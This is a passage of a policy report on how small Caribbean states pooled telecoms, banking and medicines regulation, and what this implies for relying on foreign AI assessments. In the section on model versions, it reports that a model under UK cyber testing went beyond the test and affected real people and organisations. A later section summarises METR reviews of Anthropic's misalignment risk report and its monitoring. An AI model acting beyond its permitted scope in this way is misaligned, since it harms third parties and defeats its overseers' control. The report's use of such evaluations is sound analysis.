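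Cable and Wireless completed the purchase in March 2015. About three months later, ECTEL wrote to propose changes to the company's existing licences, as the Jamaica Gleaner's *ECTEL to hold talks with Cable and Wireless on merger* (2015) reported. It wanted a minimum speed and price for basic broadband, an open internet, protection for existing customers and access to the company's infrastructure for competitors. The talks ended without agreement in March 2016, according to Freedom SKN's *Cable & Wireless and telecoms regulator fail to reach agreement in merger talks* (2016). The company had little reason to make concessions because it had already completed the purchase.

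After the talks failed, ECTEL said it would rely on the existing acts and work to get the new communications bill passed, because the bill would give it more power. Parliaments took years to pass that bill. In 2025 St Vincent's commission described its market as a duopoly that did not clearly serve consumers, and said its price controls on dominant companies were inadequate.

### What this means for AI

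ECTEL is a good template for the parts of AI governance that do not depend on new national laws. A shared unit could test an AI model or advise a ministry on a contract as soon as it had staff, and no parliament would need to vote on the results. ECTEL itself might be able to take on some of this work, because under its treaty the council can assign it further functions by a resolution passed by majority vote. However, ECTEL's stated purposes all concern telecommunications, so a general AI mandate would probably need a treaty amendment that every member accepts.

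The advisory arrangement is too slow for making rules on AI. ChatGPT appeared about a month after St Vincent's parliament passed the communications bill, and several generations of AI models succeeded one another while the old act remained in force. Governments can avoid some of this delay by agreeing at the outset on powers they may need later. For example, before any serious AI failure has occurred, they could require companies to notify them of such failures. The same islands have accepted binding regional decisions in banking, so they chose to make the telecommunications regulator advisory.

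Even with better laws, an AI regulator would lack ECTEL's main source of influence over companies. A mobile operator needs frequencies and a licence, which governments can withhold, but a developer that sells access to a model over the internet needs neither. Telecommunications regulators already have this problem with messaging, calling and video services, which St Vincent's commission describes as operating outside formal oversight while taking revenue from licensed companies. Satellite internet providers may also be foreign, but their satellites use radio spectrum, so the commission was able to consult on licences and fees for them in 2025.

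Governments could still order licensed internet providers to block an AI service, but this would be a crude measure. Some people could get round the block with software that disguises their location, and the rest would lose a service they rely on. Blocking would also be hard to reconcile with the open internet that ECTEL demanded from Cable and Wireless.

The lack of a licence also affects the budget. Companies paid for ECTEL, and its members received money back from it. An AI unit would have no spectrum to charge for, so governments or donors would have to fund it. St Vincent's commission has proposed a regional data protection fund with yearly contributions from large platforms such as WhatsApp, Netflix and Google. Companies that depend on ECTEL for their frequencies have run up millions of dollars in unpaid fees, so platforms that need nothing from it are unlikely to pay unless the islands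 find something else to withhold.

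## Finance: one central bank with power over the banks of eight members

The five ECTEL states use the Eastern Caribbean dollar, as do Antigua and Barbuda and two British territories, Anguilla and Montserrat. These eight members have a little over 600,000 people and form the Eastern Caribbean Currency Union. Their shared Eastern Caribbean Central Bank (ECCB) can license a bank in any of them, or revoke its licence, without a minister's consent, while ECTEL can only recommend. Five governments signed both treaties, so their size cannot explain this difference in power.

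### The treaty and the ministers

Seven governments signed the treaty creating the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank (ECCB) on 5 July 1983, and Anguilla joined later. The bank replaced a currency authority that dated from 1965, when all the members were still British territories, so they had no national currencies to give up. Each member then passed an act giving the treaty the force of domestic law.

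The consolidated treaty (Eastern Caribbean Central Bank, 2016) leaves broad policy to ministers. Each government appoints a finance minister to the Monetary Council, which must meet at least twice a year and in practice meets three times, according to the bank's *Monetary Policy*. The council's decisions on money and credit bind the bank. Five ministers make a quorum and a simple majority of those present is usually enough, so three votes can settle a matter for all eight members. Every minister must agree, however, to change the currency's external value or the rule that the bank must hold foreign assets worth at least 60% of the currency in circulation and its other demand liabilities.

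Below the council, a board with one director from each government oversees the bank, and each director must consider the interests of all the territories. The council appoints the governor for five years and can dismiss one only if two-thirds of the board find permanent incapacity, serious neglect or misconduct, or if the governor goes bankrupt or receives a serious criminal conviction. Even with these protections, the International Monetary Fund's annual review, *Eastern Caribbean Currency Union 2026 Discussion on Common Policies of Member Countries* (2026), recommends more autonomy for the bank.

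The ECCB also earns its own income, mainly from investing its foreign reserves. Once its general reserve reaches 5% of its demand liabilities, it pays the remaining profits to the governments. If it makes a loss, they must cover their shares within nine months. Each government therefore has a direct financial interest in how the bank is run.

### The banking law of 2015

Before 2015, governments licensed banks much as they still license telephone companies. Under laws such as the Grenada Parliament's *Banking Act* (2005), the ECCB investigated and made a recommendation, and a finance minister decided. The ECCB drafted the *Banking Bill 2015* (2015) to replace these laws, as a model text for every member to enact.

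| | Grenada's 2005 act | Model law of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants a licence | The minister, after the ECCB's recommendation | The ECCB, which informs the minister |
| Reasons for a refusal | The minister need not give any | The ECCB must give them to the minister |
| Who revokes a licence | The minister, on the ECCB's recommendation | The ECCB |
| Where banking needs the licence | Grenada | The whole currency union |
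| Who receives the annual fee | The government | The ECCB |
| Maximum initial fine on a company for unlicensed banking | EC$500,000 | EC$1 million |

Under both laws a bank has at least 30 days to object before it loses its licence, and 14 days afterwards to appeal to the High Court. The model law sets an annual fee of EC$80,000 (about US$30,000) for a local bank and EC$120,000 (about US$44,000) for a foreign one. Saint Lucia's version, the Attorney General's Chambers' *Banking Act*, opens with the same sections as the model.

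The ECCB already supervised banks before 2015. Under Grenada's old act, it examined them, set their capital ratios and could order remedies. The new law gave the ECCB the final decision on licences, which a minister could previously withhold for political reasons. Ministers still issue regulations and can amend the schedule of fees, but only on the ECCB's recommendation. The ECCB can now issue prudential standards, which are binding rules on how banks manage their risks, without ministers' involvement.

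In St Kitts and Nevis, critics complained that finance ministers were losing control of banking, but parliament passed the bill unamended after two days of debate, according to NODAL's *Sancionan ley que busca reformar el sector bancario en el Caribe Oriental*. Opposition in Anguilla held up the law for months. The lawyer Don Mitchell replied in *Why does the new Eastern Caribbean* (2015) that the bank was not grabbing power. The act followed the minimum standards of the Basel Committee, the international group of bank supervisors.

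All six independent members had enacted the banking law by November 2015, nine months after the Monetary Council agreed on the reforms. Anguilla followed in April 2016, as The Anguillian reported. By contrast, ECTEL's communications bill had passed in only three of five parliaments after 15 years. The banking law took far more power from ministers, but several banks had already failed, and governments needed the law to deal with them.

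### Three failed banks

The ECCB took control of ABI Bank in Antigua in 2011 and of Anguilla's two local banks, the National Bank of Anguilla and Caribbean Commercial Bank, in 2013. Its emergency powers dated from a 1993 amendment to the treaty. Governments strengthened them in 2013 and again through the Government of Anguilla's *Agreement to Amend the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank Agreement, 1983* (2015). In the amended treaty, a takeover works like this:

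1. The ECCB concludes that depositors or creditors are at risk, that a bank is likely to run out of money, or that its management is unsound. It must also conclude that the financial system of at least one member is in danger.
2. It consults the Monetary Council and follows any directions the ministers give.
3. It publishes a notice in the official gazette and newspapers of the territory concerned. Control then passes to the ECCB, and creditors and depositors generally cannot sue the bank without a court's permission.
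4. The ECCB runs the bank. It can dismiss directors and staff, lend the bank money, restructure it or sell its assets.
5. It gives up control once the danger has passed or it has sold the business. The bank's directors can also ask the High Court to end the takeover.

Taking control was much faster than finding a solution. ABI Bank stayed under the ECCB for more than four years, until another local bank took over its sound business in November 2015. The Anguillan banks waited almost three years. Under the plan Mitchell (2015) described, a new regional company would take their bad loans, allegedly about half of all lending at both banks, and recover what it could. The government would then merge what was left of the two banks. A successor bank opened in April 2016, within days of Anguilla's new banking act becoming law.

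The IMF judged that the resolution of the three banks had caused no spillovers to the rest of the region, according to CARICOM Today's *Economic recovery gaining ground in OECS*. This is fairly good evidence for central control, but not conclusive, because the failure of small local banks might not have spread anyway. The reforms also made failure less likely. Searchlight reported that the 2015 bill raised banks' minimum capital from EC$5 million to EC$20 million.

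The costs fell mainly on the members where the banks were based. Under the 2015 law, the member government may set up a temporary "bridge" bank or pay to transfer deposits, and Anguilla's government took on debt to protect depositors. Large depositors lost access to part of their money. The union had no deposit insurance to share the cost and was still introducing a scheme in 2026. A government can therefore lose control of a failing bank to a regional body and still pay most of the cost.

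The surviving banks also still hold old bad loans. The ECCB told the IMF that gaps in national laws were partly to blame for the slow recovery of collateral. Although the ECCB can order a bank to clean up its loans, it cannot make a parliament modernise the law on repossessing houses.

### CLICO and BAICO

The ECCB had no such power over insurers. CLICO and the British American Insurance Company (BAICO) belonged to CL Financial, a Trinidadian conglomerate with businesses across the Caribbean. Both sold annuities in the Eastern Caribbean that worked much like high-interest deposits, so many people treated the two companies as banks. When CL Financial ran out of cash in January 2009, Trinidad and Tobago's government intervened to rescue it, but the rescue did not fully compensate policyholders on the other islands.

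The IMF estimated the currency union's exposure to the insurers BAICO and CLICO at about 17% of its annual output. The IMF saw their collapse as an example of how a single conglomerate could spread the global financial crisis through the region. Each government had its own insurance supervisor, typically a small office that saw only the local branch. BAICO was a Bahamian company, and CLICO's Eastern Caribbean business ran through Barbados. To judge whether policies sold in Grenada were safe, a supervisor would have needed to examine the group's investments in several other countries.

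After the collapse, governments planned a regional regulator for insurers, credit unions and other financial companies that are not banks, but they still do not have one. In 2026 the IMF described supervision of these companies as fragmented and urged governments to set up the latest version of the regulator, the Eastern Caribbean Financial Standards Board. The ECCB said work on the board was continuing but minimum standards for credit unions would take considerable time. National authorities wanted more guidance from the centre.

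Credit unions have been growing quickly under these national supervisors, and the IMF sees weaker lending standards and insufficient oversight. Yet credit unions report a smaller share of bad loans than the banks do. Rapid growth lowers that share, since new loans have had little time to go bad, but the comparison is still a reason not to credit the ECCB with healthier lending. The case for central control depends more on what happens when an institution fails.

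### Why governments gave up power over banks

A government gives up more by delegating authority than through the other forms of pooling, because it must accept decisions it dislikes. Three conditions made this tolerable in banking, but they hold only partly for AI.

A shared currency gives each member a stake in its neighbours' banks. If savers in Saint Lucia see a bank in Antigua collapse, they may doubt their own banks and try to move their money abroad, which would drain the reserves that support the shared dollar. A member that left would have to launch a new currency. AI doesn't tie countries together in this way, since if a hospital in Grenada uses a bad diagnostic system, patients in Dominica are no worse off unless their hospital uses it too.

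The eight members may well use the same AI system, since a few developers supply everyone. This is common exposure. It differs from contagion, where a government needs some control over its neighbour's institutions because a failure there can spread. Under common exposure, a government that knows whether the supplier's product is safe can protect its own citizens whatever the neighbours do. Common exposure is therefore a good argument for shared testing but a weaker one for a shared authority that can overrule ministers. The argument for authority is stronger where AI systems could harm people across borders, for instance if criminals used a model to attack a payment system that all eight members share.

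The bank failures also showed voters and finance ministers the danger. The Eastern Caribbean has had no AI failure on that scale, and the collapse of the insurers CLICO and BAICO suggests that one may not be enough to bring about regional regulation. Ordinary families on several islands lost their savings at once, and governments still have not created the regional insurance regulator. That required a new institution, whereas for banks governments could add powers to one that already had staff, a treaty and 30 years of trust.

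The third condition is independent income. The ECCB does not need eight parliaments to approve its budget every year, and it sends money back to their governments. An AI regulator would have no reserves to invest and, unlike ECTEL, no spectrum to charge for. It could be a department of the ECCB, but the governments would then pay for it indirectly, because the ECCB would have less profit to send them.

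Pressure from abroad has helped too. The Basel standards gave supporters of the 2015 law an answer to its critics. More recently, international scrutiny threatened members' income from citizenship-by-investment programmes, which sell passports to foreign investors, so members agreed to create a regional regulator for the programmes. The IMF called this a promising example of coordination. No foreign government is yet threatening to cut off an island for failing to regulate AI.

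The finance ministers on the Monetary Council accept the ECCB's decisions on banks, but they have kept the final say over their own budgets and missed their shared target for public debt. The target, set in 1998, was to reduce debt to 60% of GDP, and the members have since postponed the deadline twice, to 2035. Debt was still about 75% of GDP in 2025. Only Grenada has put an effective set of budget rules into practice, and the IMF found uneven enthusiasm for binding ones. A regional AI agreement without delegated powers could easily fall short in the same way.

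### AI inside the banks

The ECCB could regulate banks' use of AI without a new treaty or act of parliament. Section 184 of the model law lets it issue prudential standards on operational risk, corporate governance and any other risk it specifies. A bank that relies on an outside AI model to approve loans or detect fraud faces operational risk, because the model could make systematic errors, leak customers' data or change without notice when its developer updates it.

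This power is in regular use. The RegAlert's *Prudential Standard on Corporate Governance for Financial Institutions and Holding Companies* (2026) notice describes a binding ECCB standard on how boards manage risk, which took effect on 1 April 2026 and replaced guidelines from 2006. A standard on AI could require each bank to:

- keep a register of the AI models it uses and what they decide
- test a model on local customers before relying on it
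- have a fallback in case the supplier withdraws or changes the model
- report serious failures to the ECCB
- buy only from suppliers that will answer the examiners' questions

The last requirement would reach developers that the islands cannot regulate directly. A developer needs no licence to sell its model in Saint Lucia, but a bank needs one to operate, and the ECCB can tell the bank what to demand in its contracts. If the developer refused, banks would have to find another supplier or do without, while the public kept its access to the service. This sanction is much milder than blocking a website. It is also weak, because a few dozen small banks are not an important market. However, many of them buy AI as part of software from specialist banking suppliers, which have more reason to cooperate.

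The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank (ECCB) has begun to discuss AI but does not appear to have issued a standard on it. Its *AML/CFT/CPF Newsletter* (2025), which covers money laundering, included an item on AI in financial services. That November, Governor Timothy Antoine opened a conference for banks on financial innovation with *Navigating the intelligent age* (2025). At the next conference, a vice-president of the Caribbean Development Bank presented AI as a source of growth, according to that bank's *CDB reinforces importance of Open, Fair, and Competitive Finance* (2026).

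Other small jurisdictions have gone further. Singapore's central bank issued guidelines on responsible use of AI in October 2026 and let institutions adapt their approach to their own risks, according to Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026). *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds* (Joseph, 2026) reports that regulators in Barbados found no measurable evidence that AI was endangering the financial system, but called for closer monitoring. The ECCB could start in the same way, by asking its banks what AI they use. The treaty already obliges them to supply the information it needs for its work.

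The ECCB's powers over how banks treat their customers are less certain. In February, *ECCB to Establish Office to Regulate Conduct of Financial Institutions* (Abel, 2026) reported the governor as saying that the ECCB's authority at the time limited what it could do about complaints over fees and treatment. The ECCB has since set up an Office of Financial Conduct, which began taking complaints on 15 October 2026 from customers who had first gone to their own bank, according to HTS News 4orce's *ECCB Launches Office of Financial Conduct to Protect Bank Customers*. If an AI model wrongly turned down thousands of sound borrowers, the ECCB could act on the risk to the bank, but an individual borrower might still have little protection.

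An ECCB standard would also cover only banks. A credit union could use the same model to make the same loans, and its national supervisor would have to notice the problem and write its own rule. The standard would not help much with AI in schools, hospitals or police stations either. The treaty allows the ECCB to take on duties that other laws assign to it, so parliaments could in principle give it a broader role in AI. But its stated purposes are money, credit, a sound financial system and economic development, and its examiners are trained to review balance sheets.

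## Medicines: relying on approvals made elsewhere

Small states have much the same problem with medicines as with AI. A few large companies abroad make the product, the evidence on its safety runs to thousands of pages, and an island of 100,000 people has at most a few officials who could assess it. Caribbean governments use regulatory reliance, which means that each government draws on approvals made elsewhere but still makes its own decision on every product. They have not handed medicines to a regional authority, as eight of them did with bank regulation.

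### What reliance means

The World Health Organization's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) advises regulators to use each other's work wherever they can and to save their own staff for jobs that nobody abroad can do for them. These include watching for side effects, checking what pharmacies sell, and overseeing local manufacturers and distributors. Regulators can rely on others for almost any task, from approving a medicine to inspecting a factory, but WHO insists that the relying authority remains independent and accountable for its decisions.

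If the European Medicines Agency has approved a new blood-pressure drug, officials in Grenada do not need to repeat the trials. They can accept the agency's findings on how well it works and still refuse the drug, perhaps because an older one works nearly as well at a tenth of the price. If they accept the drug and it harms patients, Grenada's minister has to answer for the decision.

Reliance is much safer when the second regulator can see the first one's reasoning. Under a WHO (2018) procedure, the manufacturer consents to the two regulators exchanging its information, and the relying regulator promises to keep it confidential. The drug companies' international federation, IFPMA, also supports reliance, and its position paper *Assessment reports* (2019) cites a WHO survey in which regulators linked their trust in reliance to seeing unredacted reports.

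### The Caribbean Regulatory System

CARICOM's health ministers agreed in 2014 to create the Caribbean Regulatory System, a small unit inside the Caribbean Public Health Agency (CARPHA) in Trinidad and Tobago. Liberti, Extavour and colleagues (2020), in *An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines*, describe how it works. (Extavour worked for the system, so this is partly a self-assessment.) An application goes through these steps:

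1. A trusted regulator approves the product. The system accepts approvals from ten bodies, including the European Medicines Agency, the US Food and Drug Administration, WHO's own prequalification programme and six Latin American regulators.
2. The manufacturer or a local importer applies once, to the regional unit, and declares that the product is exactly the one the trusted regulator approved. A member state can also send in an application that is stuck in its own queue.
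3. Reviewers check for sameness. They compare the formulation, packaging, approved uses and factories with the original approval, and read summaries of the trials. They also check that the product keeps well in a hot, humid climate. The target is 90 days.
4. If the reviewers are satisfied, CARPHA recommends the product to every member state and shares its report.
5. Each government decides for itself whether to register or import the product, ideally within 60 days.
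6. The company must tell the unit about later changes to the product and get them approved, or it may lose the recommendation.

Steps 3 and 4 replace up to fifteen separate reviews. The reviewers can be few because they are mainly confirming that two sets of documents describe the same product. Liberti and colleagues measured how long this took in the first two years:

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
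| Products recommended | 10 | 11 |
| Median wait before the review began | 14.5 days | 48 days |
| Median review | 37 days | 66 days |
| Median total time | 57.5 days | 148 days |
| Reviews finished within 90 days | 10 | 7 |

The total time more than doubled because the only full-time officer left in December 2017 and a part-time officer did the work until a successor started in March. More of the new applications also needed detailed checking, because fewer of them came through WHO. Times returned to their 2017 level in the second half of 2018. An office with one full-time officer can evidently serve fifteen countries, but all of them face delays when that officer leaves.

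The unit has since grown to three people: a manager, a technical officer and an assistant. By June 2025 it had recommended 353 products, according to The Voice's *CARPHA strengthens medicine and vaccine oversight across the Caribbean* (2025), and had sent members 742 reports on side effects and on poor-quality or counterfeit products.

The unit's income is a weak point. From November 2019 it charged manufacturers US$300 per application and local importers US$150. Even if all 353 products had brought in the full manufacturer's fee, the total over eight years would have been about US$106,000, too little to pay three salaries for long. The system's manager explained in DIA Global Forum's *Healthy People, Healthy Spaces, Healthy Caribbean* (2023) that the Gates Foundation and the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office, have paid for much of the work.

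### How many governments use the recommendations

Guyana had registered 164 of the 353 recommended products by June 2025. The Voice also reports that Haiti had registered five and the Bahamas two. Haiti has more than ten times Guyana's population, so need does not explain the difference.

Guyana's regulator says it uses the system so that companies have a regional route when it has too many applications to meet its own 120-day deadline. Guyana also decided to use the system when its government buys medicines, according to Guyana Times' *Guyana to adopt CRS measures for procurement of pharmaceuticals*. This probably matters as much as avoiding delays, because it gives companies that want to sell to the government a reason to apply.

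Elsewhere the obstacle is often legal. Liberti and colleagues cite a PAHO finding that only 55% of countries in the non-Latin Caribbean had a law requiring medicines to be registered. Without such a law, a recommendation has no registration process to speed up. Participation is also voluntary, and a company with a recommendation must still follow each country's own procedure, which may not be worth the trouble for a market of 70,000 people. Queues persist, and in July 2026 the distributor Bryden Pi revealed a backlog of 400 drug registrations (Barrett, 2026, *Bryden Pi reveals 400-drug registration backlog*).

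But the system is more useful than the number of registrations suggests. The Bahamas has registered only two recommended products, yet its chief pharmacist credits the system with guiding her ministry's choice among the COVID-19 vaccines that donors and suppliers offered. The unit also recommended a cure for hepatitis C when no country in the region had registered one, and PAHO reports that Jamaica later registered one.

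WHO's reliance procedure for diagnostic tests has had similarly modest use. By late 2025, according to WHO, 41 national authorities had signed up but only 38 products had been registered through it. Those registrations were quick, taking 71 days on average.

Governments are considering giving the Caribbean system more authority. At a March 2025 workshop, its steering committee discussed the system's future as a regulatory body for the whole region, according to PAHO. PAHO's *Barbados makes progress towards a National Regulatory Authority* (2026) describes Barbados's work to build a national medicines authority. The two plans are compatible, since a regional recommendation is more useful to a country that has an office to act on it.

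### Buying medicines together

Eastern Caribbean governments have pooled their purchases of medicines for much longer than they have pooled reviews of them. In 1986 they set up what is now the OECS Pharmaceutical Procurement Service. According to UNOSSC's *Pharmaceutical Procurement Service*, nine members take part because a small island buying small quantities on its own often pays very high prices.

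According to a presentation by the OECS (2015), the service adds up what the health ministries need and invites about 50 selected international suppliers to bid on 840 items. The winning price is the same for every member and fixed until the next tender. Suppliers ship directly to each country, so the service needs no regional warehouse. Ministries pay through the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank, which should reassure suppliers that have had trouble collecting debts from small governments. An 11% surcharge has covered the service's costs since 1989.

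Estimates of the savings depend on the comparison. In the first buying cycle, unit costs fell by more than half from what ministries had been paying. This comparison tends to make a new scheme look better because the earlier prices came from small, badly organised orders. After decades of joint buying, few separate orders remain for comparison, and in 2015 the service estimated the price benefit of its scale at 20%.

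The surcharge reduces the savings from joint purchasing. Suppose a ministry would pay US$100 for a medicine on its own. If the joint price is 20% lower, the ministry pays US$80 plus the 11% surcharge, or US$88.80, and saves about 11%. If the joint price is 50% lower, it pays US$55.50 and saves about 44%.

Dubois, Lefouili and Straub, economists commissioned by the Center for Global Development to study pooled buying, used a better comparison. They compared the prices that pooled and uncoordinated buyers paid for the same molecule, using commercial sales data from low- and middle-income countries. The savings were as large as 50–75%. Their theory also predicts lower prices without assuming volume discounts, which is encouraging for islands whose combined orders are still small.

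Pooled buying has lasted for 40 years partly because it requires little from parliaments. A ministry only has to order its medicines, and it sees the saving on the next invoice. A recommendation to register a medicine has a less visible benefit, and the ministry still has to act on it. Joint buying of AI services would have to give governments a similarly direct benefit.

### The African Medicines Agency

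The African Union has tried a more ambitious approach, a treaty to create an African Medicines Agency. Its assembly adopted the treaty in February 2019, and it came into force in November 2021, once fifteen countries had ratified it. Rwanda became the agency's host in 2022. The agency got its first director-general, Delese Mimi Darko, a former head of Ghana's regulator, in mid-2025, more than six years after the assembly adopted the treaty. In 2026 the agency is still at an early stage, and national regulators and regional groups of countries that review medicines jointly still do most of the work.

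CARICOM took three years to get from the ministers' agreement to the first recommendations, with one full-time officer. It could move faster than the African agency because it put its unit inside an existing agency and left every decision with national governments. The African agency has a much harder job, with 55 potential members and more than a billion people, but it may eventually do more, because it is meant to coordinate inspections and joint reviews of complex medicines across the continent. A group of small states that wanted help with AI soon would do better to copy CARICOM.

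### Why reliance suits medicines

Three things make reliance work for medicines. The product sold in Georgetown is the same one European regulators examined. The relying regulator can see the assessment, or enough of it to follow the reasoning. And local differences matter little, because a drug that lowers blood pressure in Portugal will also do so in Saint Lucia.

Regulators have begun to rely on foreign approvals for products that vary more and change faster than medicines. IMDRF (2026), the international forum of medical device regulators, recommends reliance for devices because technology is developing faster than regulators' budgets are growing. Many countries treat diagnostic software as a medical device, so a health ministry that wants an AI tool for reading X-rays may already be able to rely on a foreign approval.

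For general-purpose AI models, China comes closest to approving products before sale, as medicines regulators do. Since August 2023 it has required generative AI services for the public to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. This could help a small state judge a Chinese model, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer theirs to the public in China. For their models, the available assessments come from four kinds of body:

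| Who assesses | What they can examine | What an outside government can read |
|---|---|---|
| National AI safety institutes | Models that developers agree to share, sometimes before release | The reports that each institute chooses to publish |
| The EU's AI Office | Documents it demands from developers, and models it tests itself | Little beyond published decisions and summaries |
| Independent evaluators | What a company agrees to show them | Their reports, sometimes after the company's redactions |
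| The developers | Everything | A public version of their own risk reports |

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position because the EU's AI Act lets it require information from developers of general-purpose models. The Office must also protect their trade secrets. Malta and Cyprus have representatives on the board that advises the Commission on the Act, but Barbados and Fiji do not.

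Relying on another regulator's approval also helps only a government that has its own decision to make, and most small states make none when a new AI model appears. Reliance would be useful mainly to a ministry choosing a supplier, or to the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank if it set terms for banks' use of AI.

### Is it the same model?

A medicine's formula stays fixed unless the manufacturer applies to change it, but developers often update AI models after release. They can also change the instructions and filters around a model without changing the model itself. An assessment from March may therefore not describe the system a teacher in Dominica uses in June.

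The tested version can also differ from the public one on the day of the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the cyberattack abilities of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, with internet access and without the safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This is valuable evidence of what the model can do if the safeguards fail, but an official relying on it would need to know that it is poor evidence of how often a customer would encounter such behaviour.

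The product a ministry buys is often a further step away. A supplier might combine a model with patient records and its own instructions to make a tool for clinics. Testing the underlying model would be like testing a drug's active ingredient, which shows little about whether the finished tablet dissolves properly.

The Caribbean system's rule on changes would be a good starting point. A recommendation could name the exact version of a model and its safeguards, and lapse if the developer changes either without notice. However, drug companies accept this rule because they want the recommendation, whereas AI developers do not currently need one and change their products far more often.

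The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, favours assessing a whole company periodically over assessing each model at release. Company assessments would stay useful through several model updates, and a small government could consult them when deciding whether to trust a supplier. They would be less helpful in deciding whether a particular product is good enough for a hospital.

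### How much evidence can outsiders see?

Liberti and colleagues found that the trusted regulators gave the Caribbean system no confidential information when it reviewed products they had approved. Busy agencies see little benefit in negotiating confidentiality agreements with very small ones. The system can still review products because applicants must send it the main documents and some trusted regulators publish much of their reasoning online.

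With AI, the missing evidence can change the conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the danger from the company's own models as of mid-July. One section argued there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. The public version left out some of the internal version's content.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), read the internal version. In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher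 risk. Unpublished examples in the internal version also suggested to them that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence implied.

An official in Suva with only the public report could have reached the same verdict as METR for the wrong reason. The reason affects how long the verdict holds. If the risk is low because monitoring is good, the next model may be safe too, but if it is low because the model's abilities are limited, the next model may not be, since each new model is likely to be more capable. Anthropic had already released a newer model, Opus 5, by the time METR's review appeared.

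METR based its review entirely on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions. A drug company has no such rights over the US Food and Drug Administration's review of its product.

Redaction mattered more in METR's next study of Anthropic, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

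Redactions have removed less from other assessments. METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

These statements about redactions help governments that will never see the evidence judge whether the published text is a fair guide to what the evaluators knew. A small state could decline to rely on any assessment unless the evaluator says who could edit it and whether the missing parts affected the result. This rule would be easy to apply, though at present it would exclude some of the most informative work.

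### Do local conditions matter?

For medicines, the Caribbean system asks for one extra piece of evidence about local conditions. A tablet that is stable for two years in Toronto might not last that long in Port of Spain, so the applicant must supply results from storage in hot, very humid air. Reviewers accept the rest of the foreign assessment.

Small states could similarly rely on tests done elsewhere for some AI risks. A model that can help a criminal break into a bank's computers can do so from anywhere, so a test in London is as informative for Saint Lucia as for Britain. These tests are also the most expensive and dangerous to run, which gives small states another good reason to rely on others for them.

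An AI model's everyday performance depends much more on the place. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union found that speech and language models do worse on Caribbean English and Creoles, so an accuracy score measured abroad may be too high for a clinic in Kingstown. Advice on tenancy law or school exams can also be right in one country and wrong in the next. Relying on approvals made elsewhere cannot fill these gaps, and somebody in the region would have to run the extra tests.

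The gaps are large enough that ministries should give little weight to a general statement such as "the British institute has tested this model." Officials need to know which risk the testers examined. A good result on cyberattacks doesn't show whether the model understands a patient from rural Jamaica.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. UK AISI gave this list, which does not include New Zealand, in February 2026 and again in July. No Caribbean or Pacific island state belongs. Singapore is the only member that could be called small, though the EU includes small countries such as Malta.

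The network began in November 2024. A year later its members dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name reflects a narrower focus on how to test AI well.

It shares mostly methods. Members completed their first joint public guidance for outside evaluators around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper records. Three members also published their own papers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete AI systems instead of the models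 inside them, which is close to what a health ministry needs to know about a clinic tool. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to first identify the decision a test will inform, then start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about how evaluators reach their results, except for details that could help people misuse AI, such as test questions on biological weapons or ways round a model's safeguards. This exception should not be a serious obstacle to relying on the results. A minister in Tonga needs to know that a model failed a test on biological weapons, how severe the failure was and whether the developer has fixed it, but does not need to see the questions.

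Any small state can therefore read the institutes' views on how a test should work. It has no right to see their unpublished results and no part in deciding what they test next. For medicines, WHO fills this gap through its prequalification programme, which assesses products itself and can share the reports in confidence with governments that sign up to its procedures. The AI network offers no such service to outsiders.

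National interests also influence what members share. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) said the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. This is normal for a government agency, but a small state would be taking a risk if it relied only on American assessments of American companies. It could reduce that risk by also consulting British, European or Singaporean results.

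Small states have existing ties to some of the ten members. Five (Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Kingdom) belong to the Commonwealth, as do many small states, and Australia is also in the Pacific Islands Forum. A regional body could ask one of these institutes for its unpublished findings under a single confidentiality agreement covering all the body's members, which the institute is more likely to find time for than fifteen separate agreements.

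The Caribbean Regulatory System is a reason not to expect too much from this. It represents fifteen governments, but the large medicines agencies still did not share confidential reports with it because they had little to gain. An AI body would have a better chance if it could offer something in return, such as test results on Caribbean Creoles or Pacific languages, which are among the few things the large institutes lack.

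## What a shared AI testing and incident unit could do

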